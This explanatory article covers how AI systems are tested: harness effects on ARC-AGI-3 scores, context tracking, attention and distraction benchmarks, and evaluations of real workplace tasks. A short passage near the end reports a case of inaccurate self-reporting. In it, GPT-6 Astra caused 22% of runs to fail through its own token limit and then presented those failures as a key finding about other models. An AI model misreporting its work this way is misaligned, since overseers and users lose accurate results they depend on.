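When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games in two harnesses. The Standard harness supplies the information needed to solve each game, but the model keeps only what it writes in visible notes for later turns. The rest of its reasoning is lost. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, which preserve the model's reasoning state between requests, in a form that ARC Prize cannot read, and compact long conversations.

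ARC Prize ran both harnesses at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost | Difference in score (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
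| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

The two scores usually quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, compare maximum effort in one harness with high effort in the other. At the same effort, the gap between harnesses ranges from 36 points to more than 80. The Provider Adapter also cost less every time, probably because the model did not have to keep reconstructing information it already had. On the games Astra solved in both harnesses at the same effort, the Provider Adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens.

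In the Standard harness, more reasoning effort generally helped, although "none" beat "low", which ARC Prize does not explain. In the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter beat Astra at maximum effort in the Standard harness by 34 points.

Since the weights were the same, the low Standard scores cannot mean that Astra is unable to work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. At maximum effort in the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In the Standard harness, it did less well at passing its conclusions on to the next turn in writing. ARC Prize admired the precision of its notes and found that Astra had developed an algebraic shorthand for recording objects, positions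 and planned moves, but something useful still seems to have been missing from them.

A harness with memory does not solve the games by itself. ARC Prize's *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard* lists an agent called OpenClaw, which has both memory and code execution, at 5.2% in May. The scores on this board are unverified results on the public games, posted by outside teams and ARC Prize. But a harness can supply the ability if its makers build enough into it. An April entry on the same board, called "Human Intelligence Harness", scored 95.3%, and ARC Prize describes it as having "maximum human intelligence" built in.

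### Which harness gives the fairer result

ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness for comparability and because it believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. However, the people in the baseline played under different conditions. They remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, as a model does when its reasoning is preserved, and they had no scratch pad for written notes. A person who forgot her reasoning after every move and had to rely on notes would surely play worse too.

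The Provider Adapter is the better harness for comparing Astra with people, by the principle of matching conditions. The Standard harness is better for measuring how well different models decide what to write down. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It also tried Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, where the model could run code and wrote tools such as a maze solver. The human players had no such help, so ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

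TNW distinguishes the two more sharply, arguing that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. This is true for a developer who buys access to the model and builds the rest. But TNW also acknowledges that the Provider Adapter uses documented features open to any developer, and OpenAI had already recommended the same two settings in July because its own products use them. The Provider Adapter score is more relevant to customers of those products.

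Neither score is evidence of long-term memory. The model plays the levels of a game in a single run, and nobody tests two days later whether it still knows the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues would require recall in a new session as evidence of storage, so even the 99.9% score is evidence only about reasoning and working memory. That score also comes from a narrow kind of task. ARC Prize notes that the games are deterministic and closed-ended, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

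### The scores over 2026

The table below gives ARC Prize's official scores for leading models. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the launch. The paired scores from October and November come mainly from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news account of the results that ARC Prize released on 4 December.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
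| March | All leading models | Below 1% | – |
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model without naming the harness. It is presumably a Provider Adapter score, because Faisal gives 81.2% for the Standard harness. The same column lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95%, and a reader could easily attribute the whole difference to two months of progress in the model. TNW admits that its launch coverage made this comparison. The rise in the Standard harness was still very large, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

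Better models account for much of the year's improvement. Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8% to 30.2% without a Provider Adapter, and The Decoder reports that ARC Prize attributed its lead to stronger logical reasoning. By November, the choice of harness also affected the ranking. Claude Fable 5.2 led by 11 points in the Standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra was slightly ahead in the Provider Adapter, where the three newest models in the table all scored above 97%. The differences between them in the Standard harness probably have more to do with keeping notes than with understanding the games.

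A system from ARC Prize's competition shows how much a model can do with notes. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that runs Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a freely available Chinese model, on a single graphics processor without internet access. The agent tests its ideas about a game with short batches of actions, then saves confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts in files that persist beyond the context window. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games. The competition used different games and limits from the official tests, so the score does not show that the agent is better than Astra in the Standard harness.

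Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices rather than to any single component. Burnell and colleagues could credit the whole system with learning the games, while Hendrycks and colleagues might call its files another contortion. The files count in the agent's favour under the test of who filled the store, because the agent discovered the rules they contain.

### Stating what was tested

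A report on an AI system should let another tester set up the same system and should make clear which part of it could have produced the result. Six steps cover most of this.

1. Name the model, its version, the reasoning effort and the date of the test.
2. Name the harness and its version, and list every tool that the model could use, including search and code execution.
3. Say what the harness carried over from one step to the next and from one session to the next, what it discarded, and whether the model, the harness or a person chose what to keep.
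4. Identify the set of tasks, and compare scores only within the same set.
5. Say what the human participants had, including notes, tools and practice.
6. If a tool could supply the answer without the ability under test, report the result with the tool on and with it off.

For Astra's best score, the statement might read: "In September 2026, ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at high effort in the Provider Adapter harness. The harness preserved the model's reasoning state between requests and compacted long conversations. Astra scored 99.9% on the semi-private games, at a cost of $18,817. The human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter. The test did not cover memory between sessions." For the client's assistant, the report should say whether Tuesday's conversation was new, whether the assistant or the harness saved the date rule, and which format the assistant used when the tester switched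 the notes off.

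## Checking whether a system keeps track of context

Testers can check context tracking sooner than the other properties, often within one conversation. It has three requirements, and a system can meet one while failing another.

- **Holding information.** An hour into the meal, the waiter still knows that one guest cannot eat nuts.
- **Updating it as things change.** When the guests swap seats, he connects the allergy with the new chair.
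- **Staying consistent.** At dessert he does not recommend the walnut cake, or take an order that he has already sent to the kitchen.

The working memory tests that Hendrycks and colleagues propose, including the list-reversing task, check whether a system can hold and update information. GPT-5 earned 4 of the 10 points available for working memory, a category that also covers sound, images and video. Most of these tasks are short, so checking consistency over a day's work requires separate tests.

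### How a transformer reads its context

Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass every token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an operation called attention, which lets a token draw on the tokens before it. This operation has little to do with selective attention in people.

For each token, the layer computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The value is the information that the token can pass on to later tokens. The key determines which later queries will match it. To process token *i*, the layer compares its query with the key of every token so far, turns the results into shares that add up to 1, and mixes the values in those proportions:

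$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i} s_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad s_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_m}}$$

Here q, k and v are the queries, keys and values, s is the share that token *i* gives to token *j*, and o is the output. When the assistant is about to write a date, a large share should go to the tokens of the client's instruction about dates.

The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same when new tokens arrive, so the system stores them instead of computing them again. This store is the key-value cache, and it grows with every token. Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads per layer (heads are copies of the attention operation that run in parallel). If each key and each value has 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes, one token needs

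$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes},$$

or about 328 kB, where the first 2 stands for the key and the value. A million tokens need about 328 GB. For comparison, the weights of a model with 70 billion of them take 140 GB at the same precision, so the cache for one long conversation can be more than twice the size of the model.

As a text gets longer, computation grows faster than memory use. Each head makes a thousand comparisons for the thousandth token and a million for the millionth, so it makes about *n*²/2 for a text of *n* tokens. Ten times as much text therefore requires about a hundred times as many comparisons.

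The cache also explains why holding information is easier for a transformer than updating it. If the client changes her date rule, the keys and values of the old rule remain in the cache beside those of the new one. Later tokens can encode the change, but the model still has to work out which rule applies every time it writes a date.

### Cheaper ways to keep context, and what they lose

A layer with a **sliding window** keeps the keys and values of only the most recent tokens. With a window of 4,000 tokens in every layer, the model above needs 1.3 GB to store them, however long the text is. Older information can still get through indirectly, because tokens inside the window have drawn on earlier ones. But this information is condensed, and exact details such as a phone number are likely to be lost. Developers therefore often use sliding windows in some layers and full attention in others.

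**Recurrent state.** Other designs replace the growing cache with a table of fixed size that the network revises at each token. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* gives the rule for one of them, Gated DeltaNet, as the 2026 paper sets it out:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^\top$$

S is the table, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a table unchanged. The term in brackets removes some of what the table held under the current key, and the last term writes the new value there. The number β sets how much to replace, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the whole table to keep. With the dimensions used above, such tables would take 21 MB in total, as much as the cache for 64 tokens. The model cannot go back to the original wording. Old entries fade, and entries with similar keys interfere with one another,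 but the design lets a new value overwrite the old one.

**Compaction.** The harness can also shorten the text itself by putting a summary in place of older context. In the procedure that *CompactionRL* (2026) describes, the last few turns stay in the context word for word. According to *Slipstream* (2026), agent systems now use compaction routinely and well before the window is full. (An agent here is a model that works through a job by taking actions with tools.)

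*RECAP* (2026) explains that at the next compaction, the model summarises its previous summary together with everything since. A detail therefore lasts only if every round keeps it. If each round had a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, the detail would have a 59% chance of remaining after five rounds. The damage from one poor summary is also hard to trace, because its effect depends on many later actions and perhaps on further summaries.

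Summaries lose more than facts. In *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, Min, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on the model MiniMax-M3 through 147 tasks in a set of simulated apps, comparing summarising with deleting the oldest text. With room for 16,000, 8,000 or 4,000 tokens, deletion worked as well or slightly better. Summaries were clearly better only under the tightest limit, below 4,000 tokens, where they scored 72.8% against 42.2% for deletion. The apps favour deletion because the agent can look up anything it has forgotten. For the same reason, the harm the summaries caused can't be explained by facts being out of reach.

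Min and colleagues looked for the harm by restoring the same moment in a task and letting the agent continue from either the raw recent history or the new summary. Across 590 compactions, the agent's first action after a summary ran into an error or a block about 11 percentage points more often. The agent also repeated more of its earlier lookups. At the end of a task, with room for 2,000 tokens, it recognised that it should stop in 45% of samples, compared with 67% when it had the full history. It seems to have lost track of how far it had got in the task. The study tested one model in one environment, so the effect sizes may not carry over to others.

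Compaction can help too. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, the small model Qwen3-VL-8B got 26 questions wrong late in a long conversation but answered them correctly after compaction, probably because the summary brought the evidence back into view. OpenAI has also added a safeguard to Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes.

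### Finding one passage, then several

In the easiest test, known as finding a needle in a haystack, an evaluator inserts a sentence into a long text and asks the system to retrieve it. This checks only whether the system holds information. In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues showed that models did worse when the fact they needed was in the middle of a long input than when it was near the beginning or end.

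The leading models have largely overcome that weakness on simple searches. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models and found that the commercial ones had near-perfect recall at 512,000 tokens, so they cannot be missing much in the middle. They may still have the weakness on harder tasks, where their performance is far from perfect.

A harder test, MRCR, uses needles that look alike. A conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about the sea, and the model has to reproduce the fifth poem. On the version with eight needles, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3% between 512,000 and a million. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, scored 91.5% and 73.8% on the same two ranges.

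GraphWalks requires a model to combine passages. The input is a long list of links between points, and the model has to find, for example, every point that links directly to a given one, or every point that it can reach in a certain number of steps. According to Agentpedia, which quotes Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 on direct links with a million tokens of input. On the version with several steps, it scored 91.1 at 256,000 tokens and 79.4 at a million. The model did worse when the input was longer and when the task took more steps, and a test that only asked it to find one sentence would not have revealed either problem.

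### Following a value through many updates

Suppose a system makes each update correctly 99% of the time, and a single mistake makes the final answer wrong. After 100 updates, its chance of being right is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. If it makes each update correctly 99.9% of the time, the chance is about 90% after 100 updates but falls to about 37% after 1,000. To have an even chance of being right after 64,000 updates, the system could make only about one mistake per 92,000 updates.

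This calculation assumes that mistakes are independent and that nothing corrects them. Whether it applies depends on the kind of update. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces a test called StateBench with four levels of difficulty, each of which corresponds to an operation in a computer program:

1. A variable gets a value once and keeps it (x is 4).
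2. A new value replaces the old one (x was 4 and is now 2).
3. The new value depends on the old one (add 5 to x).
4. Two variables exchange values (x and y swap).

At the second level, the model only needs to find the latest value, because each replacement removes any earlier mistake. The client's date rule is usually at this level. At the third and fourth levels, a mistake carries through to the end. The waiter whose guests keep swapping seats is an example of the fourth level.

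The benchmark tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash on sequences of up to 64,000 updates. All four did well on the first two levels. On the third and fourth, they did no better than guessing once the input reached somewhere between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The transformer design may be part of the reason. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no standard transformer can solve the fourth level in a single pass for sequences of every length. In a separate experiment, the StateBench team trained small networks from scratch on sequences of up to 256 updates. The transformers never fully learned the fourth level, even at the lengths they had trained on. Networks with recurrent state learned it at those lengths but failed beyond a certain length. They handled the first three levels perfectly at up to 64,000 updates.

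A reasoning model can get round the single-pass limit by writing out each step, but this uses a lot of tokens. Yen and colleagues tested models on a cup game with 100 tables, each with five cups and three balls, in which the model has to say where the balls on one table end up after a long series of swaps. One open model listed the swaps one by one and hit its output limit at number 817. Even leading models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than simple guessing strategies on this game and two similar tasks at 512,000 tokens. Doubling the output limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens did not help the open models that Yen and colleagues tested this way.

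The cup game also tests whether the model can pick out the relevant swaps, since only about one in a hundred concerns the table in question, so it is not a pure test of updating. But another of their tasks supports the StateBench ranking. When they changed a coin-counting game so that most moves swapped piles instead of adding or removing a coin, scores on shorter inputs fell by as much as half.

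How much such failures should count depends partly on whether a system could use tools for the task. Yen and colleagues instructed the models not to rely on code, but a product with a code interpreter could solve the cup game by writing a ten-line program. They note that a person could solve these tasks given enough time, but a person would want pen and paper for thousands of swaps. To match the conditions, a test would give both the person and the model either a few dozen updates without aids or thousands with notes and tools. The unaided result matters most where no program can do the tracking, for example when an assistant follows who has agreed to what over a long negotiation.

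A test's format can also skew its results. In the StateBench experiments, the open models did much worse on a sequence presented as spreadsheet cells than on the same updates in the format of an older, well-known benchmark. A tester should try at least two or three formats before concluding that a model can or cannot keep up with changes.

### Conversations whose requirements arrive over several turns

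People seldom state everything they want in their first message. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban, Hayashi and colleagues turned complete instructions into conversations that reveal one piece at a time. In one of their examples, a boy wants 60 snowballs and can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. The answer is five hours, but a model that answers before it is told about the melting will say three and then have to abandon that answer.

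Average performance across 15 models fell from about 90% with the full instruction to 65% in conversation, and the drop appeared even in conversations of two turns. Most of the drop came from unreliability. The best attempts at a task were only a little worse than with the full instruction, but the gap between the best and worst attempts was much wider. The models tended to answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely on their earlier wrong answers.

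Those models are now old, but several studies from 2026 find the same decline in newer ones. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, used 414 tasks in mathematics, programming, database queries and tool use. They also tested what happens when the user discusses a change. In one shopping problem, the user asks for four bags, suggests two instead, and then accepts or rejects the idea. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models.

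| How the model receives the task | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Everything in one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several turns | 55.4% |
| The same, plus two questions that change nothing | 51.0% |
| The same, plus a change that the user accepts | 49.9% |
| The same, plus a change that the user rejects | 47.4% |

The rejected change hurt performance most, even though it left the task unchanged. The wrong answers often included the rejected or outdated requirement. This is what one would expect from a cache that keeps old and new requirements side by side, though the study does not establish the cause. Even when the whole task came in a single message, adding a rejected proposal lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2%.

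The eight models include some small, older ones, but recent models declined too. Over all 414 tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 95% to 61% when the task was spread out, and GPT-5.6 Luna fell from 93% to 63%. Programming was the exception for Luna, whose score fell only from 96% to 93%. On database queries, five of the eight models scored 42% or 43%, although they differ a good deal in strength. Such similar scores suggest that the way the test splits or marks these tasks lowers the results, so the test may exaggerate the overall decline.

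Other studies found smaller losses. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) repeated the experiment with five models and found drops of 14 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 19 for the older GPT-4o and 22 for a Qwen model. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) measured an average loss of 5.4 points for Luna even when the model could retrieve documents. In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), where users revise their requests or switch to different ones, accuracy fell in most cases by up to about 30% of its single-message level.

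Studies of real conversations are harder to interpret. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses questions from real patients, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 for the first answer to 59.0 for the second, but patients' second questions may be harder than their first. The other experiments avoid this problem by giving the same task both ways.

None of these studies covers the strongest models released since September. OpenAI acknowledges that its earlier models sometimes treated a message sent mid-task as a new goal and lost track of the original request. It describes Astra as better at taking in new requirements without dropping the old ones, but gives no score for this. The decline is well established for models from the first half of 2026, but it is uncertain whether the current leading models share it.

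### Why the advertised window is not the usable length

A model's accuracy can fall long before its context window is full, for at least three reasons, so the window's advertised length does not indicate how well the model will use the text in it.

- The shares in the attention formula always add up to 1, so each additional token competes with the ones that matter.
- Long texts may be scarce in training. The open models that the StateBench team examined had trained mainly on texts of up to 8,000 tokens, with a later stage of up to 64,000. On the second level of updates, their accuracy dropped noticeably beyond the first of these lengths.
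- The model's reasoning needs room as well. Yen and colleagues prepared inputs of a million tokens but did not run them, in order to leave space for it.

Token counts for the same text also differ between models. Inputs of 512,000 tokens for one model often exceeded 600,000 for others, so the million-token windows of two models may not hold the same amount of text.

A tester can measure a system's usable input length by choosing a standard and finding the longest input on which the system meets it. The scores below, from Yen and colleagues, are for Google's open model Gemma 4 31B.

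| Test | 8K tokens | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple recall | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| GraphWalks | 75.1 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 42.7 |
| MRCR, four needles | 91.1 | 73.8 | 71.7 | 64.7 | 62.8 |

If a model must keep at least 90% of the score it gets at 8,000 tokens, its usable length is at least 128,000 tokens for simple recall, 64,000 for GraphWalks and 8,000 for MRCR. One model therefore has several usable lengths, and the relevant one comes from the test most like the job. For long chains of swaps, the usable length is below 64,000 tokens even for leading models, according to the StateBench results. Conversations can go wrong after two turns, when the context window is almost empty, so a longer window would not prevent those failures.

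### Recognising the failure in real work

Outside a benchmark, a system that has lost context usually drops a constraint (such as the client's date format), contradicts something it said or decided earlier, or repeats work it has already done.

An agent that loses track of context may repeat work, which can look like diligence. In *T1* (2026), an account of training an agent for long jobs, a faulty setting caused 98.3% of attempts at a full summary to fail, leaving the agent with only a fragment of its history. It redid completed work, and the average job grew from 22 turns to 30. Because a rise in turns could equally mean useful extra effort, *T1* recommends checking what the agent still knows after each compaction before changing how it is rewarded.

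The same check helps with the other two symptoms. If the client's rule was missing from the context when the assistant wrote the wrong date, the harness or the summary lost it. If the rule was there, the model failed to apply it. The tester can then put all the current requirements into one fresh message. If the assistant now gets the date right, the task was not too hard, and the problem came from the conversation. When the assistant contradicts itself, the tester also needs to check whether the earlier answer was wrong, because the assistant is right to abandon a wrong answer.

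A tester could check the client's assistant against all three demands in an afternoon. The client gives her date rule at the start and asks for several reports. Midway she suggests putting the month first, then decides against it. Later she asks for numerical dates in one table only. The tester lets the conversation run until the harness has compacted it at least twice, then requests a final report and a list of what is already finished. The report should use the original format everywhere except in that table, and the list should match the record. Since reliability suffers more than best performance, the tester should repeat the conversation perhaps ten times and count the runs that are right throughout.

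## Checking whether a system picks out what matters

An assistant can have a client's entire file in its context window and still write a report about the wrong things. Testers therefore have to check a system's ability to select what matters separately from its ability to store information. This includes selecting the passage in a text that bears on the question and the problem in a job that deserves the time.

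### Attention in people and in transformers

The network operation called attention dates from 2014, when Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio built a translation network that weighted the words of the source sentence differently as it produced each word of the translation. The operation is easily confused with the psychological ability of the same name. Every transformer performs the operation, even an untrained one that produces gibberish. A recurrent network without the operation could, in principle, pass a test of selective attention by keeping the relevant information and discarding the rest.

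In their survey, Akinrele and colleagues argue that attention makes processing depend on context but doesn't give a system a lasting focus on its goals, memories and surroundings, so the system may overlook important information. This is a fair description of the attention operation, which computes new weights for every token. It doesn't show that a whole system lacks a lasting focus, because a goal written in the context window can influence every later token.

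Attention weights are also poor evidence of what a model treats as important. In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues found that language models often give a large share of attention to the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. The likely reason is that the weights in each attention head must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful. A coloured map of the weights would therefore suggest that the opening words were important even when they weren't.

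Behaviour is a better guide, and the parts of attention that Burnell and colleagues list give a tester five things to check.

| Part of attention | A check | How a pass can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capacity | Increase the number of contract clauses that one answer must satisfy until the system drops some | Capacity for text may differ from capacity for images or sound |
| Sustained focus | Put equally easy errors at line 10 and line 400 of a ledger | The harness may have split the ledger into short, separate jobs |
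| Ignoring distraction | Give the same problem with and without irrelevant material | Training may have included that kind of distractor |
| Shifting | Halfway through, ask for late payments instead of overcharges | The newest instruction may be easy to follow because it is the most recent text |
| Noticing the unexpected | Include an important change that the instructions do not mention | A system that flags everything will flag this too |

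### How a relevant token loses its share

In the attention formula, a function called softmax turns the scores, which compare the query with each key, into shares. Softmax is exponential, so a token's share depends on how far its score is above or below the others.

Suppose only one token is relevant, and it scores 10 higher than each of the *n* others. Its share is then e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + *n*), where e¹⁰ is about 22,026. The last column below gives the lead the token would need to keep the 96% share it has when *n* is 1,000.

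| Other tokens | Share with a lead of 10 | Lead needed for 96% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 96% | 10.0 |
| 100,000 | 18% | 14.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 2% | 16.9 |

To keep the same softmax share, an item's score must lead the others by an extra 2.3 points each time the length grows tenfold. Petar Veličković and colleagues proved in 2024 that softmax shares must spread out as the number of items grows if the scores stay within fixed limits.

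Real models do much better than the example suggests, because training can produce leads well above 10 and a model has many chances to find the token. A network with 80 layers and 64 heads per layer computes 5,120 sets of shares for every token it processes. One head might find the passages about dates, and a head in a later layer might then pick out an instruction among them.

Even a 2% share can be enough. If the values of the million other tokens point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel out when the layer mixes them. Their combined contribution is about a thousandth the size of a single value, and the relevant token's contribution is about twenty times as large.

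The cancelling fails when a distractor resembles the target. In the earlier case of 1,000 other tokens, adding one that scores only 1 point below the relevant token reduces the relevant token's share from 96% to 71% and gives the distractor 26%. In the client's file, an old version of the date rule could therefore do more harm than hundreds of pages of unrelated invoices, and a tester who adds only random filler will miss this.

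Sparse attention limits the competition by letting each token draw on only some of the earlier ones. In DeepSeek's 2025 model V3.2-Exp, a small scoring component that uses little compute compares the current token with all the earlier ones and selects 2,048 of them for the full attention operation. A relevant token with a lead of 10 then gets about 91% of the attention however long the text is, provided the component selects it. Otherwise it gets none in that layer. Sparse attention thus reduces gradual dilution but makes the model depend more on the accuracy of the first selection.

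### Adding irrelevant material to a solvable problem

The simplest experiment is to add irrelevant information to a problem that a model can solve and compare the results. In 2023, Freda Shi and colleagues did this with 100 school arithmetic problems. In one, Lucy has $65 in the bank, deposits $15 and withdraws $4, and an added sentence gives Maria's monthly rent. They varied the added sentence's topic and whether its numbers were a plausible size, among other things. Of the problems that a model had solved with ordinary prompts, it solved at most 18% consistently across all the kinds of added sentence. Telling the model that it could ignore irrelevant information helped.

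In 2024, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple added irrelevant details that were more likely to mislead. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 190, but several models subtracted the five smaller kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65% across the models tested, and by 17.5% for OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first models trained to reason at length.

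Irrelevant information still distracted reasoning models in 2025. Meghana Rajeev and colleagues found that adding a remark about how much cats sleep to a mathematics problem more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. They had searched for sentences that would cause errors, so the result describes a deliberate attack more than everyday clutter. Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits someone has who holds an apple and an orange, and surrounded them with irrelevant probabilities or code. The Claude models they tested became more distracted as they reasoned for longer.

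These experiments measure more than distraction. Nearly every number in a school arithmetic question is needed for the answer, so a pupil who ignored one would usually be wrong. A model that subtracts the small kiwis may have been right to consider the sentence about them but guessed wrongly why the author included it. Some people would make the same guess, so the models' results need to be compared with those of people solving the same altered problems.

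The evidence on models from 2026 is less direct. In March, Burnell and colleagues listed attention among the areas where benchmarks still had large gaps. The clearest evidence comes from Chen and colleagues' experiments, in which the rejected proposal almost doubled the error rate even when the whole task came in one message. However, they did not test the strongest current models.

The rejected proposal resembles the real request because it concerns the same quantities. A model that solves open problems in mathematics probably wouldn't be misled by Maria's rent. Old drafts, superseded prices and abandoned plans are a more serious test, and they are common in office files. According to Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us*, the simulated workplaces in the APEX-Agents benchmark typically contain many files and applications that the task does not need. Scores on such a benchmark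 include the effect of distraction, but to isolate that effect, the tester would have to run each task again without the irrelevant files.

### Choosing what deserves effort

At work, irrelevant material is often true, well written and on topic, and the hard part is deciding how much each thing matters. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. Graders marked the results by hand against the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

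On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had difficulty picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. That preference could make the other faults worse, because a model that cannot identify the weak parts of its draft has no good basis for deciding what to improve.

An earlier round in October shows such failures in more detail. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on data centres and research design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background information as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest score, with 65% of the points on the grading rubric.

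*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports two failures from that round that are relevant to selection. Fable 5.1 was asked for a graphic and given many examples of the house style, but it put too much information into the chart for it to communicate effectively, while a designer at Epoch AI produced a clean, simple one. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs ended without an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

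An error like Astra's can distort everything that follows. If a model is right in 80% of the runs it finishes, but 22% of its runs are cut off and counted as wrong, its measured accuracy is only 62%. Astra gave the missing answers a prominent place but did not check whether its own settings had caused them, so it erred in judgement as well as attention. A tester could separate the two by giving the model the same results in a new conversation and asking which of them might come from the set-up. If the model then identified the token limit, it had the necessary knowledge but had failed to recognise that the cause was worth checking.

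The averages are weaker evidence about prioritisation than these cases. A system can score well on a rubric by meeting many easy requirements while missing the one that matters, and Hong and colleagues warn that the 65% may reflect success on easier items. They found the models better at generating promising research directions than at turning them into experiments that someone could run. The standard is also demanding. A capable new employee with one attempt and nobody to ask might fail some of these tasks too, so the results compare the models with finished professional work more than with people under the same conditions.

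Other benchmarks of office work have produced similar results. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a set of 91 tasks, of which the best model, Claude Fable 5, fully solved only 3%. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable results. Stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that emerged only from reading several sources together. These omissions would be easy to overlook in a quick review because the work looks complete.

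Surge AI's *HANDBOOK.md Agents* describes a benchmark of 50 professional tax assignments with 1,789 files, in which an agent has to identify issues the client may have overlooked. An attempt passed only if it met 95% of the rubric, and the strongest model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, passed 10.8% of attempts. Because the threshold is so strict, a low pass rate may come from errors in tax law or arithmetic as easily as from missed issues.

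Deciding when to interrupt someone is another form of prioritisation. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps itself and asking when the answer could change the outcome. This rule is sensible, but the system has to identify which gaps are routine, and the client might not consider the month-first format in one table routine.

### Whether a test with a stated goal can measure this

Most benchmarks give the system a goal, which does part of the prioritising for it. An instruction to find the error in a spreadsheet reveals that the spreadsheet contains an error, that there is only one, and that finding it is worth the effort. Someone who receives the same spreadsheet at work has none of this information.

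However, a tester can't mark a test without a goal, because what counts as a distraction depends on the goal. A broad goal can still leave most of the choices open. The strategy game Slay the Spire has an obvious aim, but a player has to decide at every step which threats to prepare for. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of its games at the basic difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85%. Poor priorities may partly explain the low win rate at the hardest difficulty, but they can't be distinguished from poor calculation using these figures alone.

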